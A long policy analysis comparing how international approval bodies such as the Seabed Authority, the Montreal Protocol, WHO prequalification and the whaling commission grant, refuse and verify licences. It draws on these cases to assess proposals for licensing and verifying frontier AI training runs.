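The methyl bromide figures are sums of the yearly totals from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. They include some requests for which no amount was approved. Israel, for example, asked for 232 tonnes for 2011 and received none. The panel's tables do not separate refusals from withdrawals.

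The WHO's figures are harder to interpret. Citeline's *New ePortal To Simplify Processing & Tracking Of WHO Prequalification Applications* reported more than 1,000 applications in one year. According to Health Policy Watch, the WHO has added an average of 47 medicines, 12 vaccines and 8 diagnostic tests to its list each year since 2010. A refusal rate can't be calculated from these figures, because they cover different periods and products, and some applications may concern changes to products already on the list. Health Policy Watch also notes that the WHO publishes no comparable data on how many applications it receives and reviews.

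### What a refusal rate can hide

Suppose that the 31 seabed contracts in force in January 2026 came from 31 independent applications, and that the Authority refuses each application with probability *r*. The chance that it would approve all 31 is (1 − *r*)³¹. The highest refusal rate compatible with this record at the 95 per cent level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/31) ≈ 9.2 per cent

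The Authority could therefore refuse one application in eleven on average and, by chance, not have refused any yet. Seven of the 31 contracts belong to pioneer investors, whose plans the Authority had no real choice about approving. Without those seven, the upper limit on the refusal rate rises to about 12 per cent.

Even this calculation wrongly assumes that the applications were independent. For example, UK Seabed Resources holds two contracts with the same sponsor. Approving one application also probably makes it harder to refuse a similar one.

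They were not a random sample of possible projects either. A company applies only if

*q* × *V* > *c*

where *q* is its chance of approval, *V* is the value of the approval and *c* is the cost of applying. Suppose that an approval is worth $4 million and an application costs $1 million. A company then needs at least a 25 per cent chance of success. If 60 companies are certain to pass and 40 have a 10 per cent chance, only the 60 apply and the body refuses nobody. If applying were free, all 100 would apply and the body would refuse about 36. The body is equally strict in both cases.

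### Screening before filing

Governments often filter out weak applications before an international body receives them. The US EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* explains that the agency reviewed methyl bromide users' applications before the government nominated any of them, and that a full round took up to three years. A company applying to the Seabed Authority needs a sponsoring state and must pay a $500,000 fee. The Authority also helps its existing contractors succeed. In October 2025, its secretariat sent all of them guidance on applying for an extension (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The Council approved all nine extension applications that the Commission considered in 2026.

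More submissions can fail when there is less screening. Many of the submissions for emergency Ebola and Zika tests were poor, and most failed.

Government screening only partly explains why refusals are rare. The parties to the Montreal Protocol cut methyl bromide requests that governments had already screened. Impossible Metals Bahrain had a sponsor but still applied to the Seabed Authority before settling its ownership, funding and operating partner.

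### A right to approval

Some bodies, such as the Seabed Authority when it licenses exploration, must approve anyone who meets their criteria. Extensions of the Authority's exploration contracts are even easier to get, because every contractor can cite the lack of mining regulations as a reason for needing one.

The WHO also lists medicines that meet its standards, but manufacturers often struggle to qualify. A right to approval therefore makes refusals rare only if the criteria are easy to meet, or if nobody checks them closely. The Seabed Authority's critics think its checks are too weak. Pew Charitable Trusts' *‘Significant Inadequacies’ Persist With International Seabed Authority Processes* (2023) compared the Authority's assessment of the environmental impact of exploration with best practice, and called for urgent reform.

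The Commission does ask questions about riskier work. In 2026 it reviewed a German environmental impact statement for a nodule collector test planned for 2027 and sent it back with further questions. But these questions came years after Germany received its contract.

### What happens without agreement

The Seabed Authority approves a plan its Commission recommends unless large majorities of the Council vote against it. The Montreal Protocol's ban applies unless governments agree on an exemption, so the United States had to negotiate again when the methyl bromide talks failed in 2003.

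These opposite defaults probably explain part of the difference between the two records, but not why the Seabed Authority's Commission has been so accommodating, since a simple majority of its experts can decline to recommend a plan. Governments do not vote on WHO approvals, yet the WHO also left Sputnik V undecided instead of refusing it.

### Fees and goodwill

An approval body may hesitate to refuse applicants who help fund it. The Seabed Authority has reason to value its contractors' payments. In July 2026, 49 of its members were at least two years behind with their contributions, and six of these had never paid anything, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

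There is no direct evidence that money has affected the Authority's decisions, and the WHO's record suggests that fees need not make a body lenient. The WHO charges manufacturers, yet it removed Meril's tests from its list in January 2026. Manufacturers also have more to lose than the WHO does. The Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Navigating complexity to improve global access* values the market for prequalified products in poorer countries at $3.5 billion, far more than a single manufacturer pays in fees.

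### Governments judging other governments

When states apply or act as sponsors, the governments on the deciding body may expect to be applicants one day. In July 2026 the Seabed Authority's Council considered NORI's extension together with applications from a German government institute and a Chinese association, and approved all three in identical decisions. A government that opposed NORI's extension by widening the test could have made its own next extension harder to get.

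National authorities may find it easier to refuse a company. According to *UN opens up more deep sea areas for mining*, New Zealand's authorities rejected a $70 million plan to mine iron from the sea floor a month before the Seabed Authority issued seven exploration licences. The comparison is imperfect because mining does far more damage than exploration, and the Seabed Authority has never had to decide whether to approve a mine.

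The methyl bromide record is the best evidence against this explanation. Every applicant was a government, but the parties still cut developed countries' requests by 14 per cent overall. They cut developing countries' requests by about 25 per cent between 2015 and 2023, counting the panel's figures country by country. Developing countries may have faced larger cuts because they had less bargaining power, but they also applied a decade later, when reviewers knew more about the alternatives.

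### Fear of exit

A body may approve an application because it fears that a refusal would drive the applicant out of the system. This could explain NORI's extension, since its sister company was already seeking an American permit. However, governments gave a legal reason for approving the extension, and the Authority had been extending other contracts for years before any contractor's corporate group threatened to leave.

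The fear of exit probably had more influence when governments wrote the rules. The 1994 concessions brought industrial countries into the seabed system, and companies that apply today benefit from those concessions without threatening to leave.

A body may refuse a member even when it is right to fear that the member will leave, as the Whaling Commission did before Japan left. CITES suspended the trade of Mexico, which was free to leave but would not have reopened its export markets by doing so.

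### Good management or undemanding rules?

Scholars of international law have similarly debated why states usually comply with treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993) and related work, Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states seldom break rules deliberately. They attributed most violations to unclear treaties, a lack of money or skilled officials, and social or economic changes that a government cannot control. They therefore considered punishment less useful than discussion, technical help and openness about what each state is doing.

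Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. In their analogy, a school district cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent, and its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district. The orchestras may have switched to easier music, so the result doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

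The equivalent of difficult music is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation: how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In a simple version of their model, a state that cheats gains *G* once and then loses *L* in each of the next *T* periods. Cheating does not pay if

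*G* ≤ *L*(δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*)

where δ measures how much the state values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.95 and *G* is three times *L*, four periods of punishment are enough. If *G* is more than 19 times *L*, even permanent punishment is too weak. Downs and colleagues worked through an example with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of punishment could support a 5 per cent cut, but no punishment could support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

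Downs and colleagues considered the early Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the reduction in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. But companies may have cut their emissions early because they expected the treaty, which makes this evidence weaker. Downs and colleagues also admitted that some arms treaties made deep cuts without strong enforcement, although the collapse of the Soviet Union may explain those cuts.

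A body's refusal rate means little unless one also knows what the body demands. Seabed exploration contracts demand fairly little. The contractor has to survey the seabed, test equipment and study the environment, and a company that hoped to mine would do much of this anyway. Commercial mining raises much harder questions about money and environmental damage, and governments have failed for years to agree on rules for it. This pattern is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict.

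The Authority's supervision of its contractors fits the Chayes view better. In July 2025 the Commission identified nine contractors whose performance needed attention. According to the International Seabed Authority, one had answered the Commission's questions satisfactorily by March 2026, and another seven had by July. The Commission could not review the ninth contractor's answers because of the court case. Letters and questions were enough to get satisfactory answers in most cases, though the Commission's report does not show how much the contractors changed their work.

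The methyl bromide case supports both sides. The rules initially required very little of American growers but became much stricter over the next decade, without any fines or trade penalties against the United States. Chayes and Chayes could credit the yearly reviews and technical advice. Downs and colleagues could reply that alternatives to methyl bromide became better and more common, which reduced the benefit of cheating, and that members could still restrict trade with a country that left the treaty.

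The Chayes explanation works less well for Starlink in Iran. The rule is unclear, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but a clearer rule would not by itself let the ITU make Norway follow it.

### What makes a body selective?

There are too few approval bodies to measure the effect of each feature separately. Comparing similar cases still suggests that four features matter.

One factor is who bears the burden of proof. A government that wants to use methyl bromide must prove its case every year, whereas the International Narcotics Control Board cannot change a government's estimate of its drug needs without that government's consent. This helps to explain why very low morphine estimates can remain in place year after year.

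Frequent renewal also helps, as long as the applicant has to pass a serious test each time. The American strawberry exemption shrank under yearly reviews. Extending seabed contracts more often would add paperwork without making the Authority much more selective, because the test is so easy to pass.

Independent inspection matters most when applicants can falsify their evidence. The WHO found the evidence against Semler and Meril by visiting them, though earlier visits to Semler had missed the manipulation or taken place too early to detect it. Reviewers who cannot visit can sometimes compare applicants instead, as the methyl bromide committee did.

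Finally, a body can more easily refuse an applicant that others can replace. After the Semler fraud, patients stayed on the affected medicines while the WHO waited for new studies, and Cambodia kept exporting macaques despite implausible birth records. In both cases the evidence justified tougher action, but patients or buyers would have had to find another supplier first.

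## Can a body license an activity that it cannot see?

A refusal means little if the applicant can go ahead without anyone noticing. An approval body, or someone who reports to it, has to be able to detect three things:

- activity without a licence, such as a secret chemical plant;
- activity beyond the licence, such as a fleet that kills more whales than its limit allows;
- false statements in an application, such as a drug study with substituted blood samples.

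A method that can detect false records from applicants may be useless for finding activity by those who never apply. For example, WHO inspectors can find invented records at a laboratory whose client has applied for a listing, but they have no reason to visit a factory that never applied.

### What gives an activity away

Activities differ in their observability, meaning how readily outsiders can detect them and judge their scale.

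| Activity | Without a licence | Beyond the licence | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite transmissions | The signals themselves | Interference that other operators measure | Requests for proof that a satellite is in use |
| Seabed mining | A ship that stays over the site and has to land its ore | Mostly the contractor's own reports | Comparison with other surveys |
| Narcotic drugs | Police seizures | Import and export records that do not match | Figures that look odd beside earlier ones |
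| Medicines for UN buyers | Buyers check the WHO's list | Factory inspections | Inspections and comparison of raw data |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Air measurements | Production reports and air measurements | Comparison with other users' needs |
| Whaling | Ships at sea, and genetic tests of meat on sale | Observers on board | Comparison of catch data between fleets |

Radio is the easiest case because a transmitter must emit a detectable signal to be useful. Seabed mining would be hard to hide too, since a ship must stay above its machinery and then bring thousands of tonnes of rock into port. Damage to the sea floor is much harder to check, and the Seabed Authority depends largely on what its contractors report.

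Whaling resembles seabed mining in this respect. Anyone could see the ships, but people outside the fleet rarely saw the catch.

### How Soviet fleets hid a third of their catch

The Soviet Union signed the whaling convention in 1946 and began breaking its rules two years later. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales in all and did not report 178,726 of them. Most of the hidden catch came from the Antarctic:

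| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke whales | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they caught, probably to make their totals credible. These invented whales cancel out some of the hidden ones in the overall totals. Counting only the species they under-reported, the fleets hid a catch of about 190,000 whales in the Antarctic and the North Pacific.

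The estimate is unusually reliable for an illegal activity because the Soviet government kept accurate records for itself. Planners set production targets, and crews earned a bonus of 25 per cent for meeting them and 60 per cent for exceeding them by a fifth. In 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed that the figures sent abroad were false. Researchers then recovered secret reports by the fleets' scientists, managers and inspectors, many of them from a state archive in Vladivostok. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that one biologist, Dmitriy Tormosov, had kept more than 57,000 records of individual whales. The researchers also interviewed former whalers and compared the true figures with the official ones. They had to estimate the catch of about 4,000 sperm whales because records for three years were missing.

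Soviet inspectors on board knew that ships were breaking the rules. In 1966, inspectors on the factory ship *Dalniy Vostok* recorded that it had taken 4,391 of its 6,006 whales in violation of the rules. They reported this to Moscow, where the ministry usually put the production target ahead of the rules.

Other countries had strong hints. Soviet fleets returned two numbered tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but said they had found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Humpbacks became so scarce that shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed. In the early 1960s, three scientists assessing whale stocks for the Whaling Commission found the Soviet figures so strange that they left most of them out. But the convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and the Norwegians kept quiet at the Commission because they feared the Soviet Union would abandon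 its agreements.

### What the observers changed

Norway proposed international observers for whaling in the mid-1950s, but they did not start work until 1972. The Soviet Union first said that a scheme would be worthless while some whaling countries were outside the convention. Later it demanded a new division of the catch before it would agree, and at one point it would accept observers only from communist countries. An internal Soviet report from the early 1960s explains the resistance. It recorded that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in breach of the rules, and that observers would end those catches.

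Large-scale illegal catches stopped once observers were on board. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, found that the Soviet Union's reported sperm whale catches in the North Pacific match its internal records for 1973 and 1974, but not for earlier years.

Japanese data changed as well. Before 1972 a female sperm whale had to be at least 11.6 metres long. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared Japanese reports from the Southern Hemisphere with the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted in similar waters:

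| Female sperm whales | Total | At least 11.6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet fleet, true records, 1960–71 | 5,536 | 2.8% |
| Japanese reports, 1960–71 | 5,799 | 98.1% |
| Japanese reports, 1972–79 | 1,665 | 9.1% |

The first two rows are good evidence that Japanese whalers had exaggerated lengths. The researchers attribute the later drop to the observers, but the Commission also lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres in 1972. Whalers then had much less reason to report a small female as 11.6 metres long, so the drop does not show how much the observers contributed.

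The observers also missed things. Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones, while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that a single observer could not watch the deck day and night, and that crews would distract him with a fake celebration and a bottle of vodka. Some observers helped record three undersized whales as two larger ones.

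Partial inspection can strongly deter cheating if the whalers cannot predict it. If inspectors see a random half of all landings, the chance that they miss every one of ten illegal landings is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. But Tillman, who supervised an American observer programme at Japanese coastal stations, recalled that whalers lied about landing times and sent his inspectors to the wrong station. His team saw half the landings at best, and the whalers had some control over which ones it saw.

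### How air samples exposed CFC-11 production

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol has banned production of the gas worldwide since 2010, and countries had reported making almost none since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but decline.

Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys CFC-11 slowly, over about half a century. Scientists can therefore calculate emissions from the amount in the air:

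*E* = *B* / τ − *D*

*E* is the quantity emitted in a year, *B* the quantity in the atmosphere, τ the average lifetime of the gas and *D* the yearly fall in *B*. If the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas with a lifetime of 50 years, it loses 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes a year, someone must have emitted the other 50,000. If the fall later slows to 37,000 tonnes a year while the total has hardly changed, emissions have risen to about 63,000 tonnes.

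Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 at remote measuring stations fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They calculated that emissions had increased by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of this apparent increase. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

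A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the source. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes brings polluted air from the mainland, and traced that air to its origin with computer models of the weather. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

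This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because many regions have no suitable station nearby. The Conversation (2019) described these gaps in the network and called for more stations.

Air samples could show which province the CFC-11 emissions came from, but not which factory or industry. The Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. The treaty's parties asked their scientific panel for a report on the emissions. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before 2013, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). The publicity and the closures probably both contributed to the fall, but the measurements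 cannot show how much each contributed.

The first study came about five years after the increase began. This was much quicker than the discovery of the Soviet whale catch, and it did not depend on a government opening its archives. The increase could be detected because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, but few other activities leave such a lasting trace.

### What outsiders can see of AI training

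A training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, but it needs chips, buildings and electricity. The run described at the start uses 10,000 chips for about five weeks to perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, the run draws 14 megawatts. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) puts the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours, or an average of 47,000 megawatts. The run would account for 0.03 per cent of that and would be hard to pick out. A run a hundred times larger, completed in the same time, would draw 1,400 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces, and a site of that size would be hard for outsiders to overlook.

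The supply of chips is easier to follow than their use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. According to the brief, with enough cooperation inspectors could verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how much of it goes to training, and where the training data came from.

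Other properties are much less visible:

- **What the chips are computing.** A building's power use does not reveal which model is running inside it.
- **The purpose of a run.** A developer can use the same chips to train a medical model or a general one, or to serve customers.
- **Later training.** A developer can improve a finished model with further training, which may need far less computation than the original run.
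- **Capabilities.** Researchers cannot yet reliably work out what a model can do by examining its internal workings. They have to test it, and a test can miss an ability that it was not designed to find.

A licensing body could therefore detect a very large unlicensed training run more easily than it could check whether a licensed one followed the terms of its licence.

### Which verification methods exist already?

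Some of the methods under discussion are already in commercial use, but those that would reveal most are still proposals.

| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage records | How many chip-hours each customer bought | In daily use for billing |
| Confidential computing, in which a chip runs agreed code on data that neither side reveals | The result of a test, without exposing the model | Available in recent chips, but probably not secure against every state |
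| Rechecking samples of a training run | Whether the declared data produced the model | Researchers have tested it on small models |
| Power meters and network monitors that detect tampering | Energy use and traffic between chips, but not the content of the computation | Proposed |
| Verification built into new chips | Potentially any property of a computation | Proposed; experts disagree on whether it is feasible |
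| Data centres that rival states build and guard together | Sensitive computations in a place both sides trust | Proposed |

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, whose work the Board cites, developed one way to recheck a training run. The developer commits in advance to the random choices used in training, then hands over data and intermediate versions of the model so that an inspector can repeat parts of the run. Models also tend to memorise recent data for a while, so the inspector can check whether each version shows signs of the data it was supposedly just trained on. In experiments, these checks exposed many kinds of false record. But the developer has to share its model and data with the inspector, which few companies or governments would do willingly.

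Hardware methods could reduce that problem. The Board's brief gives estimates for developing them that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even if the optimistic estimates are right, replacing enough of the world's chips would take time, so the Board suggests starting with self-reporting and audit records that are hard to falsify. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers. Soviet whaling supports the case for such protection, since dozens of scientists and inspectors knew the true figures but faced punishment if they revealed them.

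### What happens to a size threshold over time?

A rule that applies above a certain number of FLOP is simple to state, but training methods improve. Developers can then reach the same capability with less computation:

*C* = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

*C*₀ is the computation needed today, *t* the time that has passed and *h* the time in which the requirement halves. Suppose that a capability which worries governments takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the level at which the EU requires notification. Three years later it would take:

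| The requirement halves every | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 12 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| 24 months | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

In all three cases the model would fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover the model again, but also many more developers and smaller sites that are harder to spot. The Board reports that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, which would mean a 64-fold increase in three years. Governments may then want to raise the threshold to avoid licensing runs that have become ordinary, but a higher threshold would miss even more models with the original capability.

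Spreading the computation over several sites creates a different problem. If a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among three providers, each sees only 4 × 10²⁴. Christoph lists such splitting among the main design problems for any system of computing permits, and the Board warns that developers can rent capacity in other countries. A threshold per site would be easy to avoid, so someone would have to add up each developer's use across providers and borders. The Narcotics Control Board does this for morphine, because an exporting government may not know what other countries have already shipped. Unlike a body that counts grams of morphine, one that counts FLOP must also decide which computations belong to the same model.

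### Does observability have to come first?

Soviet whaling is a strong argument for solving the detection problem before issuing licences. The catch limits restrained countries that obeyed them and left more whales for the one that did not. The Soviet Union also reported many of the female sperm whales it killed as males, which led the Commission to conclude that whalers were killing too many males. The Commission reduced the minimum length to encourage whalers to take females instead, although the fleets had already killed far too many females.

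However, some regimes made an activity visible by licensing it. Paired import and export permits gave governments records of a drug trade they could not previously follow. Drug companies open their factories and laboratories to the WHO because they want access to its buyers. Governments might never have started licensing either activity if they had waited until they could observe it from outside.

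Licence conditions can expose applicants who exceed their limits or make false statements, but not people who never apply, such as the operators of heroin laboratories or secret CFC plants. To catch unlicensed operators, a licensing body needs either a trace of the activity that outsiders can measure or a supplier or buyer who refuses to deal with anyone without a licence.

For AI, the Board's brief describes a system of the second kind. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the company supplying the computing power would check the notification before granting access. This resembles the rule that an exporter may not ship morphine without an import certificate. The system would work less well for developers that own their data centres, because they would be checking themselves. For them, governments would have to rely on chip sales, power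 use and inspections. Christoph proposes random audits with escalating penalties to make cheating more expensive than complying, without having to monitor every run.

Inspection rights are also easier to obtain before an activity becomes established without them. By the time governments negotiated seriously over whaling observers, Soviet fleets needed illegal catches to meet their targets, and the Soviet delegation could delay the scheme for years. The WHO could insist on factory inspections because a manufacturer that refused them could not get a listing. If AI licensing began with self-reporting alone, inspections could be delayed as whaling observers were, unless developers had to accept later inspections to get their first licence.

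## What carries over to licences for frontier AI?

In September 2026 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio urged the UN Security Council to license frontier AI as governments license nuclear power (Stanciuc, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI like nuclear power*, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Both appeals leave open who would grant approval and what would need it.

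Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before training, two would license developers or users, and three include export controls on AI chips. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. Researchers don't agree on how large a training run must be before it needs permission. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

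### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to export chips to them.

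The idea comes partly from aviation. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. The closest match among approval bodies is CITES, where national offices issue the permits and other countries can suspend trade. Like the CITES suspension that hurt Mexico's bootmakers, a suspension of AI trade would hurt companies that had broken no rule, giving them a reason to put pressure on their government.

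The comparison with AI is weaker for border controls. Customs officers can hold a container of boots, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than goods. Importing countries may also depend on the country they are supposed to punish. CITES did not suspend Cambodia's macaque exports, and many countries would find it harder still to give up American AI services. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow until the agreement collapsed.

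A certified country would also resemble a sponsoring state, which must supervise its seabed contractors. Small countries may lack the experts to do this, as Nauru's case suggests, so the proposed organisation could monitor companies directly for any government that asked.

### Chip suppliers instead of medicine buyers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips as the main incentive for countries to meet international standards. National regulators would assess large training runs in advance, and developers might eventually need their approval. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems. Participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material in a similar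 way.

Under WHO prequalification, large buyers won't purchase unlisted medicines, whereas here the sellers would refuse to supply uncertified countries. They are well placed to do so because there are so few of them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Belfield also puts the number of developers to watch at only five to ten.

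But chip sellers have less incentive to insist on certification. The Global Fund gets more reliable medicines by insisting on a WHO listing, while a chip company that turns away a customer loses a sale, so its government would have to force it to refuse. The suppliers' governments might also withhold chips from a certified country for political reasons. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for access to chips but probably not sufficient. A country that expects to be refused anyway has little reason to accept inspections.

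Belfield thought that an agency made up of American allies, without China, was more likely than one that included it. Such an agency could hinder Chinese developers but couldn't license them.

Chips already delivered also keep working. Belfield replies that they become outdated so quickly that a company without new ones cannot stay at the frontier. That is a good answer for developers that want to build the world's best model, but a weaker one for those content with last year's capabilities.

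### National testers who can call a halt

Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set the threshold and examine models above it at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the treaty's members would have to ensure that development paused. The United States and China would both have to join.

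The WHO's reliance on strict national regulators is the nearest precedent. Safety institutes would similarly have to accept each other's results, because sometimes only the institute in a developer's own country would have the security clearance to examine a model's internal workings. This would also avoid repeating the same tests in every country. However, the WHO can also inspect a factory itself, and it never listed Sputnik V although Russia had authorised it. A safety institute that distrusted a foreign result, by contrast, might have no way to check it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's institute early access to their models. Any government with major developers could disable the network by imposing a similar block.

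The institutes also lack an agreed pass mark. A generic medicine passes if its absorption falls within set limits, but Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify an AI system as safe. The signatories of the scientists' open letter that CNA describes, about 400 in all, asked for something more limited: an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents.

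### A ban with exceptions

The strictest of the four designs aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the estimated training compute of some models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The coalition would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

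Under a version of the treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, a government reports each training run in the middle range before it starts, submits the training code and gives the treaty's agency supervised access to the data. The agency can ask for intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Further training of a finished model has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. An executive council can, by a two-thirds majority, allow exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, even for runs above the general ban's threshold.

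These exceptions work like exemptions under the Montreal Protocol, but demand for them would probably grow, whereas demand for methyl bromide exemptions shrank. A developer that got an exception this year would probably ask for a larger one next year.

The limits also differ from the estimates for narcotics, which cap a country's total supply. A FLOP threshold applies to each run, so a country could do any number of runs just below it. To make larger runs hard to hide, Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored sites. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

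The limit on frontier AI is supposed to end once researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, unlike the bans on ozone-depleting chemicals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties it surveyed gives specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit.

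### One training run under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer in country A plans to train a model using 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 10,000 chips rented in country B for five weeks. The table shows how the rules of three existing regimes would apply to this run.

| | Seabed contract | Paired permits, as for morphine | Exemption from a ban, as for methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files? | The developer, with country A as sponsor | The developer applies to A, and the data centre to B | Country A, for the developer |
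| Who can stop the run? | A, or the technical committee unless a large majority of governments overrules it | A or B; B must refuse if A has used up its yearly total | The other governments, by not agreeing to it |
| What does silence mean? | Approval after 60 days, if the committee has recommended the run | No permit, so no computing time | The ban still applies |
| What does exit cost? | Exclusive rights, which the developer does not need | Computing power from members, beyond the total set for A | Trade with members in the restricted goods, such as chips |

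The seabed model gives developers the most favourable terms and is the easiest to leave. Training an AI model doesn't require exclusive rights, so a developer that left would give up even less than a company that mines under an American permit. The review might also take longer than the training run, since even UK Seabed Resources' 2012 application took about nine weeks.

Suppose that, under paired permits, A's total for the year is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its developers have already used 4 × 10²⁵. Only 10²⁵ is left, so B must refuse. The developer could make the run 17 per cent smaller, or A could file a supplementary estimate. But chips, unlike morphine, can be reused. The same 10,000 chips could complete about ten such runs a year, so the permits would have to cover computing time as well as deliveries of chips. If the developer owned a data centre at home, there would be no second government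 to check the first.

Under a ban, country A has to show that the run is necessary and that a smaller or existing model would not be enough. Reviewers could approve part of the computation, but the result would be a less capable model. The run is twelve times the treaty draft's limit and would need a special exception. If the United States and China were the only members of the executive council, a two-thirds majority would require both votes, so either could block the exception.

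A training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would fall into the draft's middle range, where the agency's failure to answer within 30 days counts as approval. But the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, and the government's only recourse is to appeal against excessive delay, so a developer could not count on an answer by any particular date.

A country that wanted to leave would also have to give notice. Finke recommends four months, because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Three quarters of the international agreements in a sample he cites require at least that much notice, and the seabed convention requires a year.

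### Cheating without jamming oneself

A radio operator whose signal collides with another's gets a worse signal, but a developer that trains without permission still gets a working model, and much of the risk falls on other people. A register without penalties would therefore do little to restrain the developer.

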